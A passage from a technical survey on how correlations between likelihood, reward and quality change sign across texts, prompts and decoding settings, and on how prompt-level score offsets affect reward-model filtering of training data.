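Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, criticize the artificial systems as unrealistic, because the quality of their translations varies too little from segment to segment. They keep the real systems and give some more weight than others to reach a chosen balance:

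β = variance of accuracy / (variance of accuracy + variance of fluency)

Both variances are between systems. With the averages of 0.36 and 0.12 above, β would be 0.75. The method chooses the possible weighting that is closest to equal weights. The ranking of several versions of MetricX and XCOMET changed with β for Chinese–English in 2023 but stayed largely stable for English–German in 2024.

No single value of β is correct for every purpose. Shayegh and Kazemi recommend writing a few pairs in which one translation is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, deciding which is better for the intended use, and adjusting β until the evaluation favors metrics that agree with those decisions. The data limit what adjusting β can achieve, because no weighting can create a difference in fluency that the systems don't have. Rankings also remained sensitive to the choice of systems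 when β was fixed.

Separate scores avoid some of these problems, and Lim and colleagues recommend that WMT raters assess accuracy and fluency independently. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic version in which a model judges fluency without seeing the source, so errors in meaning are less likely to influence the score.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

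A similar conflict between two goals can arise in reward modeling. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of two responses to a question about how to become a serial killer. The more complete response is more helpful but also more harmful, so annotators judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on either helpfulness or harmlessness preferences. On a set of AlpacaEval response pairs, the helpfulness models gave the preferred response the higher score 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 15.9 percent for the harmlessness models. The two kinds of model must have disagreed on at least about 80 percent of these pairs. The harmlessness models were sometimes better at judging answers to harmless requests. On one set of deliberately misleading instruction-following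 pairs, they were right 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for the helpfulness models.

These results show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict among responses to the same prompt. They don't show a sign reversal like the one in translation, because that would also require the two scores to rise together in pooled data, and accuracy on same-prompt pairs doesn't measure that.

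## Likelihood and reward across decoding settings

In *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues compared log-likelihood and reward across decoding settings. Individual texts with higher log-likelihood tended to have higher reward, but decoding settings with higher average log-likelihood had lower average reward. They attribute this reversal to a theorem about models trained on human preferences. The theorem is correct, but the reversal comes from differences between the decoding settings, which the theorem doesn't cover. Earlier research had found that the relation between likelihood and quality can change direction.

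### The likelihood trap

Researchers often used log-likelihood as a rough measure of quality, on the assumption that a model trained on human writing gives human-like text a high probability. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They gave it the first 20 words of a text and had it continue for 30 tokens. Crowdworkers rated 100 of these continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

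Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a decline Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was a jumble of names and symbols, one at −86 was a readable sentence, and one at −23 repeated the prompt. Length can't explain the pattern because every continuation had 30 tokens. Ordinary sampling rarely reaches the range where ratings fall, since fewer than 0.5 percent of GPT-2's samples had log-likelihoods above the turning point. Methods that search for the most probable text are more likely to reach it.

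The curve combines continuations of different prompts, and the usual range of log-likelihood varies between prompts. A log-likelihood of −58 can be unusually high for one prompt and ordinary for another, so a single cutoff works badly. When Zhang and colleagues discarded everything above the turning point, some prompts lost almost no samples and others lost nearly half.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of texts with equal log-likelihood, one sampled at temperature 0.7 and the other directly from the model. Raters clearly preferred the texts sampled at 0.7. The decoding setting must therefore affect quality in some way that the total log-likelihood doesn't measure. For example, a text with one absurd word among many predictable ones can have the same total as one whose words are all moderately predictable.

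### Information near the entropy

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation for the turning point. A text's information content is its log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so a text at −58 has an information content of 58. A model's entropy is the average information content of texts drawn from it. The paper hypothesizes that people find a text natural when its information content is close to the entropy of human language. Text is dull when it has much less information than that and hard to follow when it has much more.

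The most probable outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every sequence that occurs has about 60 heads.

Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on stories generated by a version of GPT-2 and news summaries generated by BART. For each story prompt or article, they generated one text with each of several decoding methods, and five people rated each one. They also estimated a separate entropy for each input from 100 samples, which removes the differences between prompts that blur the GPT-2 curve. The information content of human-written texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around the entropy, while that of the worst-rated texts was much lower. Good texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy significantly more often than random samples from the model.

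These results mostly concern text that is too probable. Fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts had information content above the range around the entropy, so the ratings barely test the claim that such text is worse. The generated texts for any one input also all came from different decoding methods. Some methods may produce poor text for reasons unrelated to its probability, and this design can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of probability.

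### How a curve gives different signs

If quality rises and then falls with log-likelihood, the sign of their correlation depends on which part of the curve the texts come from. In the invented example below, quality peaks at a log-likelihood of −60 and falls symmetrically on either side.

| Temperature | Log-likelihoods | Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −90, −80, −70 | 0, 5, 8 | +0.99 |
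| Medium | −70, −60, −50 | 8, 9, 8 | 0 |
| Low | −50, −40, −30 | 8, 5, 0 | −0.99 |

Three researchers who each worked at a different temperature would correctly report three different relations between log-likelihood and quality. The example has no confounder, since the same curve gives the quality of every text. The average quality is 4.3 at the low and high temperatures and 8.3 at the medium one. A developer who had tried only the low and medium temperatures would conclude that less probable text is better, and would make the text worse by raising the temperature further. A plot of quality against log-likelihood would show the curve, which a correlation coefficient hides.

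A rise and fall in accuracy is not always evidence of such a curve. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment that classified answers as correct or incorrect by comparing their log-probability with a threshold. Accuracy rose as the threshold increased to −2.5, changed little up to −1.0, and then fell. The paper concludes that probability is better for filtering out bad answers than as something to maximize. But accuracy would follow this pattern even if more probable answers were always more likely to be correct, because a very low threshold accepts every wrong answer and a very high one rejects every right answer, so the best threshold is in between.

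### How training links reward and likelihood

The next step concerns aligned models, meaning models after reinforcement learning from human feedback or similar training. The prior is the model before this training. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the prior, the ideal result for a given prompt is

q(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is the probability of text y under the prior, r(y) is its reward, and q(y) is its probability under the aligned model. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

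log p(y) + r(y)/β = log q(y) + log Z

For example, when β is 1, one extra point of reward offsets a one-unit drop in log-likelihood under the prior. A text with a log-likelihood of −10 and a reward of 2 is then as probable under the aligned model as a text with a log-likelihood of −11 and a reward of 3.

The left-hand side isn't constant, because log q(y) can vary widely between texts from the aligned model. But Tan and colleagues consider a corpus, a large collection of texts drawn independently from that model. The average of log q(y) over the corpus is almost certain to be close to its expected value, which is minus the entropy of the aligned model. Similarly, the coin's share of heads settles near 60 percent as the number of tosses grows.

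This gives their Proposition 1. For a corpus of N texts and any margin ε,

P( | average log p + (average r)/β + C | < ε ) > 1 − δ

The constant C is the entropy of the aligned model minus log Z. The probability δ of missing the margin ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of the information content across texts. If the information content has a standard deviation of 50, then V is 2,500, and a corpus of 250,000 texts has at most a 1 percent chance of missing a margin of 1.

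The proof requires the texts to be independent draws from the aligned model, and the entropy and V to be finite. Tan and colleagues prove that both are finite for transformers, the design behind most current language models, and that the chance of missing the margin then falls exponentially with N.

The proposition also requires the aligned model to fit the formula, which real training achieves only roughly. Tan and colleagues answer that every aligned model fits it exactly for some reward, found by solving the formula for r(y). The proposition then holds for that implied reward, but it doesn't have to hold for the actual reward model's scores, which are the ones a developer sees.

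### Why the proposition doesn't reverse the sign

Tan and colleagues use the proposition to conclude that average log-likelihood and average reward trade off linearly. This doesn't follow, because in a large corpus each average also settles near its own expected value. Their sum is therefore nearly constant whether they move in opposite directions or together.

Suppose log p and r/β each have a standard deviation of 30 across texts, and their correlation is +0.38. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 50. Over corpora of 250,000 texts, the average of each has a standard deviation of 0.06, and the sum of the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.1, so this sum stays well within a margin of 1, as the proposition requires. The two averages still have a correlation of +0.38, because averages of independent draws have the same correlation as the draws.

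If all the corpora came from one decoding setting, their average likelihoods and rewards would cluster tightly around a single point and correlate positively, as likelihood and reward do across individual texts. A negative correlation between the averages requires something that shifts them, such as a change of decoding setting or deliberate selection of the corpora.

### Twenty-five settings of one model

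The main experiment used three models built from Llama 2 7B: a prior, an aligned model and the reward model from its training. Tan and colleagues chose 1,000 prompts from a data set about helpfulness and had the aligned model write two responses to each, which gave 2,000 texts. They repeated this with five sampling rules at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, for a total of 25 settings and 50,000 texts. (The paper lists six versions of the rules, including two of top-p, but counts 25 settings.)

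The rank correlation between log-likelihood under the prior and reward was +0.38 across individual texts, but the correlation between their corpus averages was −0.93. Higher temperatures produced texts with a lower average log-likelihood and a higher average reward.

The correlation of −0.93 comes from 50,000 pairs of averages, but the pairs aren't independent. Generating thousands of new corpora would have cost too much, so Tan and colleagues resampled the 2,000 texts from each setting 2,000 times. Each resampled corpus has 200,000 draws, so it contains each original text about 100 times. The averages form 25 tight clusters, one per setting. Within each cluster, they vary about ten times less than averages of 2,000 new responses would, because the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of draws.

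The correlation of −0.93 effectively describes 25 points. If the settings were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.97 to −0.85. But settings that share a temperature probably resemble one another. If only the five temperatures count as separate observations, the interval runs from about −0.27 to nearly −1. The negative sign is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlation could be much weaker than −0.93.

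Tan and colleagues report a lower reward at a top-p of 0.95 than at 0.90, which doesn't fit the trade-off between likelihood and reward. The higher top-p allows more improbable tokens, so it should lower the log-likelihood and raise the reward. Yet they describe the lower reward as what they expected. This may be a slip in the writing. If it isn't, the trade-off across temperatures doesn't extend to this change in top-p.

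Tan and colleagues do not report the correlations within each setting or within each prompt, which would show what produced the reversal. The covariance formula gives a partial answer, because if covariance across all texts is positive and covariance between the settings' averages is negative, the average covariance within settings must be positive. Applying it here assumes that the ordinary correlation across texts has the same sign as the rank correlation.

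| Texts or averages compared | Relation between log-likelihood and reward |
|---|---|
| All texts | +0.38 |
| Averages of the 25 settings | About −0.93 |
| Texts from the same setting, all prompts | Positive on average, by the covariance formula |
| Responses to the same prompt in the same setting | Unknown |

The reversal between texts and settings therefore seems real. But the texts from one setting answer 1,000 different prompts, and differences between those prompts could explain the entire positive relation. Some prompts may have answers that are both predictable and easy to get right. If all the settings used the same prompts, each prompt has 50 responses, which would be enough to check this.

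Raters' preferences may also explain a positive relation between likelihood and reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 research by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which annotators tended to favor responses that were more probable under a base model, even among responses matched on correctness. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn the same preference. This preference would produce a positive relation within prompts as well, so the within-prompt correlation would help distinguish its effect from that of differences between prompts.

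### A toy model with selected corpora

Tan and colleagues also built a toy version with 1,000 objects in place of texts. They drew the aligned model's probabilities at random, then rescaled them and added noise to get the prior probabilities. The reward was the logarithm of the aligned probability divided by the prior probability, so the formula above held exactly with β equal to 1. They adjusted the rescaling and the noise until log-likelihood and reward were positively related, with a rank correlation of +0.43.

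They then built 1,000 corpora of 100,000 draws each. Across the corpora whose average log-probability under the aligned model was close to its expected value, average log-likelihood and average reward correlated at −0.92.

The toy model has no decoding settings that could explain the negative relation, which comes from how Tan and colleagues built and chose the corpora. They spread the corpora evenly over ten bands of average log-likelihood under the prior, instead of sampling them independently from the aligned model. With independent sampling, the standard deviation of a corpus average would be only 1/316 of the standard deviation across objects, so all the corpora would have had nearly the same average. Tan and colleagues used the bands to see improbable corpora as well as probable ones.

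The calculation of −0.92 then uses only corpora whose average log-likelihood and average reward add up to nearly the same total. Among these, a corpus from a higher band must have a lower average reward, just as accuracy must fall as fluency rises among translations selected for a nearly constant sum of the two. The toy experiment illustrates the proposition's algebra, but it isn't evidence that independent sampling would reverse the sign.

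A second experiment with real models has a related problem. It used a version of Mistral 7B aligned by direct preference optimization, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, so Tan and colleagues calculated the reward from the aligned model's probability divided by the prior's. They again found a positive correlation across texts and a negative one across corpora, this time −0.97. But dividing by the prior's probability automatically raises the reward of texts that are improbable under the prior, which pushes the correlation in the negative direction. The Llama experiment is better evidence because its rewards came from a separate model.

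### What temperature does to reward

Tan and colleagues reason that a decoding setting changes an aligned model the way it would change the prior, without changing the reward's influence. Raising the temperature would then make texts less probable under the prior, and the trade-off would raise the reward. However, their derivation covers only rules such as top-p that exclude improbable tokens. It assumes that the probabilities of the remaining tokens keep their proportions, which temperature changes.

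Temperature changes the influence of both the prior p and the reward r. When it applies to whole texts, the aligned model's probabilities q are raised to the power a = 1/temperature and then rescaled. Since log q is log p + r/β minus a constant, a larger a increases the weight on both log p and r/β. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses separate controls for the prior's temperature and the weight on reward. A developer who wants higher rewards can then increase the weight on reward without changing the prior's temperature.

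A formula from Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, shows which part has the larger effect. As a increases, the average of any feature of the responses to a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance of that feature with the model's log-probability. Applied to the reward of an ideal aligned model, this gives

rate of change of average reward = covariance of r and log p + (variance of r)/β

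The covariance and variance are both over responses to the same prompt at the current temperature. With many prompts, the rate is the average of the per-prompt rates, so differences between prompts do not affect it.

Lowering the temperature can make the better response more or less likely. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the worse with a prior probability of 0.8 and the better with 0.2, and β is 1. If their rewards are 0 and 1, the aligned model writes the better response 40 percent of the time, and halving the temperature reduces this to 32 percent. If the rewards are 0 and 2, it writes the better response 65 percent of the time, and halving the temperature increases this to 77 percent. Only the larger reward outweighs the better response's lower prior probability.

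In the Llama experiment, average reward fell as temperature decreased. According to the formula, this can happen only if the within-prompt covariance of reward and log-likelihood is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of the reward divided by β. If the ideal model holds, less probable responses to a given prompt therefore tended to have higher rewards, even though the pooled correlation was +0.38. That would be a second sign reversal, between prompts and responses.

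This prediction may fail for real models. Training may not have reached the ideal distribution, and developers apply temperature to one token at a time, which Zenn and Geiping prove is generally different from applying it to whole texts. Tan and colleagues found that the difference was small in their experiment, where a procedure that corrects for it accepted more than 95 percent of the original samples. The prediction is still a good reason to calculate the within-prompt correlation before using +0.38 to choose between responses.

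### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repetition of the Llama experiment with newer models. The closest test is by Zenn and Geiping, who used models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. They tested eight decoding methods on six data sets covering mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction following. They measured correctness instead of reward, and used each model's own log-probability instead of the prior's.

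| Answers compared | Relation between log-probability and correctness |
|---|---|
| Different prompts, one decoding setting | Mostly positive for models trained beyond the base stage |
| Different settings of one decoding method | Positive about as often as negative |
| Different decoding methods | No consistent sign |
| 32 answers to the same prompt | Centered on zero, except in mathematics |

The positive relation across prompts looks stronger in the main results than it is for individual answers, because Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten groups by log-probability and correlated the group averages. Rank correlations over individual answers showed the same pattern but were weaker. Base models, which are only pretrained, gave more varied results, including negative correlations on the instruction-following test.

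The covariance formula connects the results for decoding settings with those for single prompts. Lowering the temperature makes a model more accurate only if correct answers to a prompt tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. Where the relation between probability and correctness is centered on zero, lowering the temperature has no reliable effect. Mathematics was the exception, since correct answers to a problem tended to be more probable and methods that favor probable answers helped most. The relation within prompts was also more positive, on average, for prompts that a model usually got right.

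The absence of a relation within prompts affects voting. When Zenn and Geiping weighted each answer's vote by its probability, the results were mostly worse than with an ordinary majority vote. However, the within-prompt figures come from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.25, and at that temperature the answers to a prompt may be too similar for any relation to show clearly.

Higher log-probability went with lower accuracy for some combinations of model and data set, and with higher accuracy for others. These findings suggest that the negative relation across settings doesn't always hold, but they don't contradict the Llama experiment, which measured different things.

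Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found correlations of opposite signs at a single sampling temperature of 1. Their reward was the log-probability of a known correct answer, calculated after the model wrote its reasoning. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 1,000 reasoning traces for each of 100 problems per data set.

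| Data and reward | Pooled correlation with length | Average correlation within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Numina proofs, log-probability | Slightly positive | Clearly negative |
| MATH, log-probability | Negative | Negative |
| MATH, probability | Slightly negative | Slightly positive |

The decoding setting never changed here, so the traces are grouped by problem. In the last row, the probability of the correct answer is the model's expected success rate, so longer traces went with slightly higher success on the same problem but slightly lower success overall. With only 100 problems, a pooled correlation this close to zero could change sign in another sample. The correlations within problems are more reliable because each problem had 1,000 traces.

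Reasoning length changed during training in line with the correlations within problems. The training method compares traces for the same problem, so it rewards shorter reasoning when short traces score higher than long ones. Reasoning shrank rapidly on Numina, where the pooled correlation would have predicted a slight increase. On MATH, it shrank somewhat with log-probability as the reward, but not with probability.

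### Choosing a temperature or a response

In the Llama experiment, higher temperatures gave higher average reward, which is a reason for a developer to choose them. However, the experiment covered only one aligned model, one reward model and temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2, which isn't aligned, produced worse text when sampled directly than when sampled at lower temperatures. A reward model may also score the unusual texts produced at high temperatures too highly, so people should rate some of the responses before the developer settles on a temperature.

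Several responses to a prompt may all come from one setting, and the average relation within settings was positive, so the correlation of −0.93 doesn't justify choosing the least probable response. Choosing the most probable one isn't justified either, since the correlation of +0.38 compares answers to different prompts. If the developer plans to use best-of-n selection, the temperature with the highest average reward may not be the best one to sample at. As Landesberg points out, selection helps only when responses to the same prompt differ in quality and the scorer can detect the differences. A higher temperature that slightly lowers the average could still improve the best response, so the developer should compare the quality of the selected responses at each temperature.

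## Selecting responses across prompts

Within-prompt figures are useful for choosing among responses to one prompt, but they can mislead a developer who is filtering a training set. A filter compares responses to different prompts, so its results depend on each prompt's overall score level as well as the ranking within it. In recent experiments, these levels carried useful information about quality, and removing them made the selected responses worse even though every within-prompt ranking stayed the same.

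Many filters apply one cut-off to every prompt. *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns pretraining text into instructions and answers, keeps the pairs that a small judge model scores at least 4 out of 5. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a data-curation tool that averages a judge's scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty and compares the average with one threshold. For preference pairs, the chosen response must score above the threshold and the rejected one below it. With a threshold of 0.7, the tool would keep a pair scored 0.8 and 0.6 but drop one scored 0.95 and 0.75, although both gaps are 0.2.

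An alternative is to select within each prompt. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses to every prompt, fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one, and repeated the process. They selected within prompts partly because reward models usually learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

### What a prompt offset changes

A prompt offset doesn't change the order of the responses to a prompt or the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, best-of-n choices or the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the response people chose. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that an offset also leaves the ideal result of reinforcement learning unchanged. In the earlier formula for the ideal aligned model, an offset of c multiplies both e^(r/β) and Z by e^(c/β), so it cancels.

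It doesn't cancel when responses to different prompts compete. In this invented example, people gave the two responses to prompt A ratings of 4 and 3, and the two responses to prompt B ratings of 2 and 1. A developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses.

| Offset for B | Scores for A | Scores for B | Responses kept | Average rating | Scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | Both from A | 3.5 | 2 |
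| +2 | 2, 1 | 2.5, 1.5 | The better one from each | 3.0 | 4 |
| +3 | 2, 1 | 3.5, 2.5 | Both from B | 1.5 | 4 |

In every row, the reward model orders both pairs correctly and gives the better response a 73 percent chance of being preferred. No test on same-prompt pairs could distinguish the three rows, yet selecting by the scores in the first row gives the best possible set, and selecting by those in the last row gives the worst. Training on same-prompt pairs doesn't rule out the scores in the last row either.

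### Predictable levels

If real reward models had offsets that varied at random, nobody could accurately predict a prompt's average reward from the prompt alone. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues tested this in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), using 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and programming. Five language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt. The researchers then used a linear model to predict the average reward from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers representing its text.

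For a reward model from OpenAssistant, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Some of this came from differences between the four kinds of prompt, since the predictions explained only 19 to 50 percent within each kind. For two other reward models, they explained 22 to 45 percent overall, and within some kinds of prompt they were worse than guessing the average. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that training on many prompts with few responses each may push a reward model towards a single scale. Refusals may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

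A reward model's average scores can be predictable but wrong. For example, a reward model that gave every programming answer three extra points would make a poor filter. The paper's main application wouldn't reveal this error. It sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward, after subtracting a penalty for compute. The extra points would raise all the predictions for a prompt equally, so they wouldn't change which model is chosen.

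### The Poolwise protocol

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski directly measured whether the levels help with selection. In their protocol, Poolwise, an analyst pools the responses to all prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and averages their human ratings. Within-prompt pair accuracy is a separate result. To get a confidence interval, the analyst resamples the prompts and repeats the selection each time, because removing one prompt can change which responses to other prompts are kept.

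The main test uses the 378 HelpSteer prompts described earlier and keeps 30 percent of their 1,512 responses, or 454. A random 454 would have an average rating of 2.83 out of 4, and the highest-rated 454 would average 3.73. Six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected sets averaging 3.20 to 3.33, achieving roughly 40 to 55 percent of the possible gain over random selection.

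### Training with correct, permuted and omitted averages

To find out whether information about prompt levels improves selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings. If a response's error is its reward minus its rating, the average squared error over the responses to one prompt has two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors + (average reward − average rating)²

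The variance measures errors in the differences between responses, and the squared term measures the error in the prompt's average score. They trained one version with both parts and one without the squared term. In a third version, they kept the squared term but shuffled the average ratings among prompts. The shuffled averages have no relation to the prompts, so the best a model can learn from them is to give every prompt the same average score.

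They trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters on 5,239 prompts, five times per condition, and tested them on another 1,123.

| Model and averages used | Same-prompt pairs ordered correctly | Average rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7B, permuted | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7B, omitted | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6B, correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
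| 0.6B, permuted | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6B, omitted | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the version trained without averages had the highest pair accuracy but selected worse responses than the version trained with correct averages. Correct averages raised the rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points for the larger model (95 percent interval 0.072 to 0.160) and 0.095 points for the smaller one, with a gain in all five matched runs at each size. On these test prompts, random selection gives a rating of 2.850 and selection by the ratings themselves gives 3.808. Training the larger model with correct averages raised its share of this possible gain from 39 to 52 percent.

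A second experiment used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later data set. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with correct averages again selected the best set, but it also had the highest pair accuracy, so better local ranking may explain some of its advantage. Local ranking does not seem to fully explain its advantage over permuted averages, which was 0.078 points in pooled selection but only 0.021 in choosing the best of four responses to one prompt. A Bradley–Terry model's selection was 0.180 points worse, although its pair accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower. This comparison is less controlled because the Bradley–Terry model learned from preferences instead of ratings and had different training settings.

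### Subtracting each prompt's average score

Centering shifts the scores for each prompt without retraining the reward model. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve reference responses with two small language models, then subtracted the average score of these responses from the scores of the four rated responses. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six reward models.

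| Reward model | Trained on | Selected rating before | Share replaced | Rating of added responses | Rating of removed responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Pairs | 3.27 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Pairs | 3.24 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Pairs | 3.20 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| URM 8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
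| ArmoRM 8B | Ratings | 3.33 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| DPA, Mistral 7B | Ratings | 3.31 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

The change follows from an exchange formula. Responses that stay in the set contribute nothing to it, so

change in average rating = share replaced × (average rating of added − average rating of removed)

For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. The removed responses came disproportionately from prompts with good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sorted the prompts into three equal groups by how highly people had rated the responses to them. Depending on the reward model, centering selected 29 to 102 fewer responses from the top group and 28 to 91 more from the bottom group.

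A further calculation shows how much a different spread of selections across prompts could gain. Keep the scorer's ranking within each prompt, and take the top few responses from each, choosing how many so that the 454 have the highest possible average rating. The gap between the scorer's actual result and this ideal is its allocation headroom. The remaining gap to 3.73 is its ordering headroom, which only a change in within-prompt rankings could recover. For the first model in the table, the figures add up as follows:

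| Scores | Selected rating | Allocation headroom | Ordering headroom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.27 | 0.425 | 0.035 | 3.73 |
| Centered | 2.94 | 0.758 | 0.035 | 3.73 |

The whole loss from centering appears as allocation headroom because centering changes no rankings. Even the best of these reward models ordered about a quarter of same-prompt pairs wrongly, but the ordering headroom is small because the ideal allocation uses the ratings and can favor prompts where the scorer happened to rank a good response first. Only one person rated each response, so the ideal allocation also benefits from errors in the ratings, and no real scorer could recover all the allocation headroom.

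Centering also lowered quality when anywhere from 10 to 70 percent of the responses were kept. With two Claude judges, quality fell by 0.098 and 0.215 points. On a test of following explicit instructions, the share of selected responses that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, content recall fell for five of the six reward models and barely changed for ArmoRM. The loss depends on the references, and with six references from a Phi model, it was between 0.02 and 0.26 points. Subtracting only part of the average didn't help either. When a fitted formula weighted the centered score and the reference average separately, the quality of the responses it selected on new prompts was within 0.018 points of the quality from raw scores.

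Centering the ratings as well as the scores can hide this loss. On HelpSteer, the first model's scores had a pooled rank correlation of 0.45 with the ratings. The correlation was still 0.45 after Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered both, using the other responses to the same prompt. But the filter is meant to find responses with high uncentered ratings, and the centered scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with those.

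### Why a large variance share is neither good nor bad

The between-prompt variance share was 0.45 to 0.65 for the scores of eighteen published scorers on HelpSteer, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. Noise in the ratings accounts for some of this gap, because independent errors by annotators add variance within prompts and so lower the human share. Dividing 0.26 by the ratings' reliability, the fraction of their variance that isn't noise, corrects for this. Nobody measured the reliability of these ratings, but plausible values borrowed from HelpSteer2 give corrected shares from 0.32 to 0.55. The highest of these is within the scorers' range, so the scorers may not be exaggerating the differences between prompts.

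Even an accurate comparison of shares wouldn't show which scorer is the better filter. In the example with two prompts, the share is 0.69 both with no offset and with an offset of +3, because the prompts' average scores are 1.5 points apart either way, yet one case gives the best possible selection and the other gives the worst. The share can also change while the selection stays the same. For example, stretching the top of the scale changes the share but not the order of the responses.

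Selecting responses across prompts depends on whether differences in score between prompts match differences in quality. For the HelpSteer scorers, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58. Some of this correlation reflects which responses each prompt happened to receive. When the two averages came from different responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. This is not far below 0.38, the correlation between the average human ratings of two halves of each prompt's responses.

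Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction and scored the responses again. The variance shares remained large, at 0.44 to 0.79, probably because responses to one prompt share a topic and form. But the correlation with average human ratings, calculated as in the first comparison, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Large differences between prompts can therefore be almost unrelated to quality. Small differences are no better as a criterion for choosing a scorer, since the scorer with the lowest share would also have selected worse responses than the best available scorer.

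Within-prompt accuracy can't measure how a scorer handles prompts whose responses all have the same rating. This was true of 57 of the 378 prompts, which therefore supplied no pairs to test. A filter still has to handle these prompts, since it should keep four responses rated 4 and reject four rated 1. Choosing among nine scorers by the quality of their selections on half the prompts, instead of by pair accuracy, improved selection on the other half by 0.040 points. Excluding the 57 prompts removed this advantage.

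### Training scores to be comparable

Developers can give reward models information about levels by collecting comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory limits comparisons to a single prompt. When the prompts differ, the offsets no longer cancel, and training can learn them. The paper also argues that these labels should be more reliable, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. But this assumes that people can judge quality on a common scale, which may be hard when one response is a poem and the other a proof.

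Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used reactions from real conversations. A language model classified users' follow-up messages into levels of satisfaction, and the training data contained 186,000 responses at four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model learned the probability of exceeding each of the first three levels, and its score is the expected level:

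score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. An arbitrary offset would make the predicted levels wrong and increase the training loss, so this method does constrain the levels.

On 948 responses from conversations held out of training, the model was better than several reward models trained on pairs at scoring responses with positive feedback above responses with negative feedback. This supports the method, but the test favored it because the labels came from nearly the same process as its training data. Some kinds of request may also attract complaints whatever the response, and a model can improve its result by recognizing those requests.

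The advantage didn't carry over to HelpSteer. There, the larger of the two WildReward models selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six reward models above, and lost 0.165 points after centering. Among those six, the three trained on ratings selected slightly better sets than the three trained on pairs, as expected from the argument about offsets. However, the differences are small, and two of the three rating-trained models had HelpSteer ratings in their training data.

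Scores that rank responses well in one collection may still need a new threshold for another. For each of the six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. These thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the responses to the other half, but on HelpSteer2 five of them kept 46 to 60 percent.

### From better-rated data to better models

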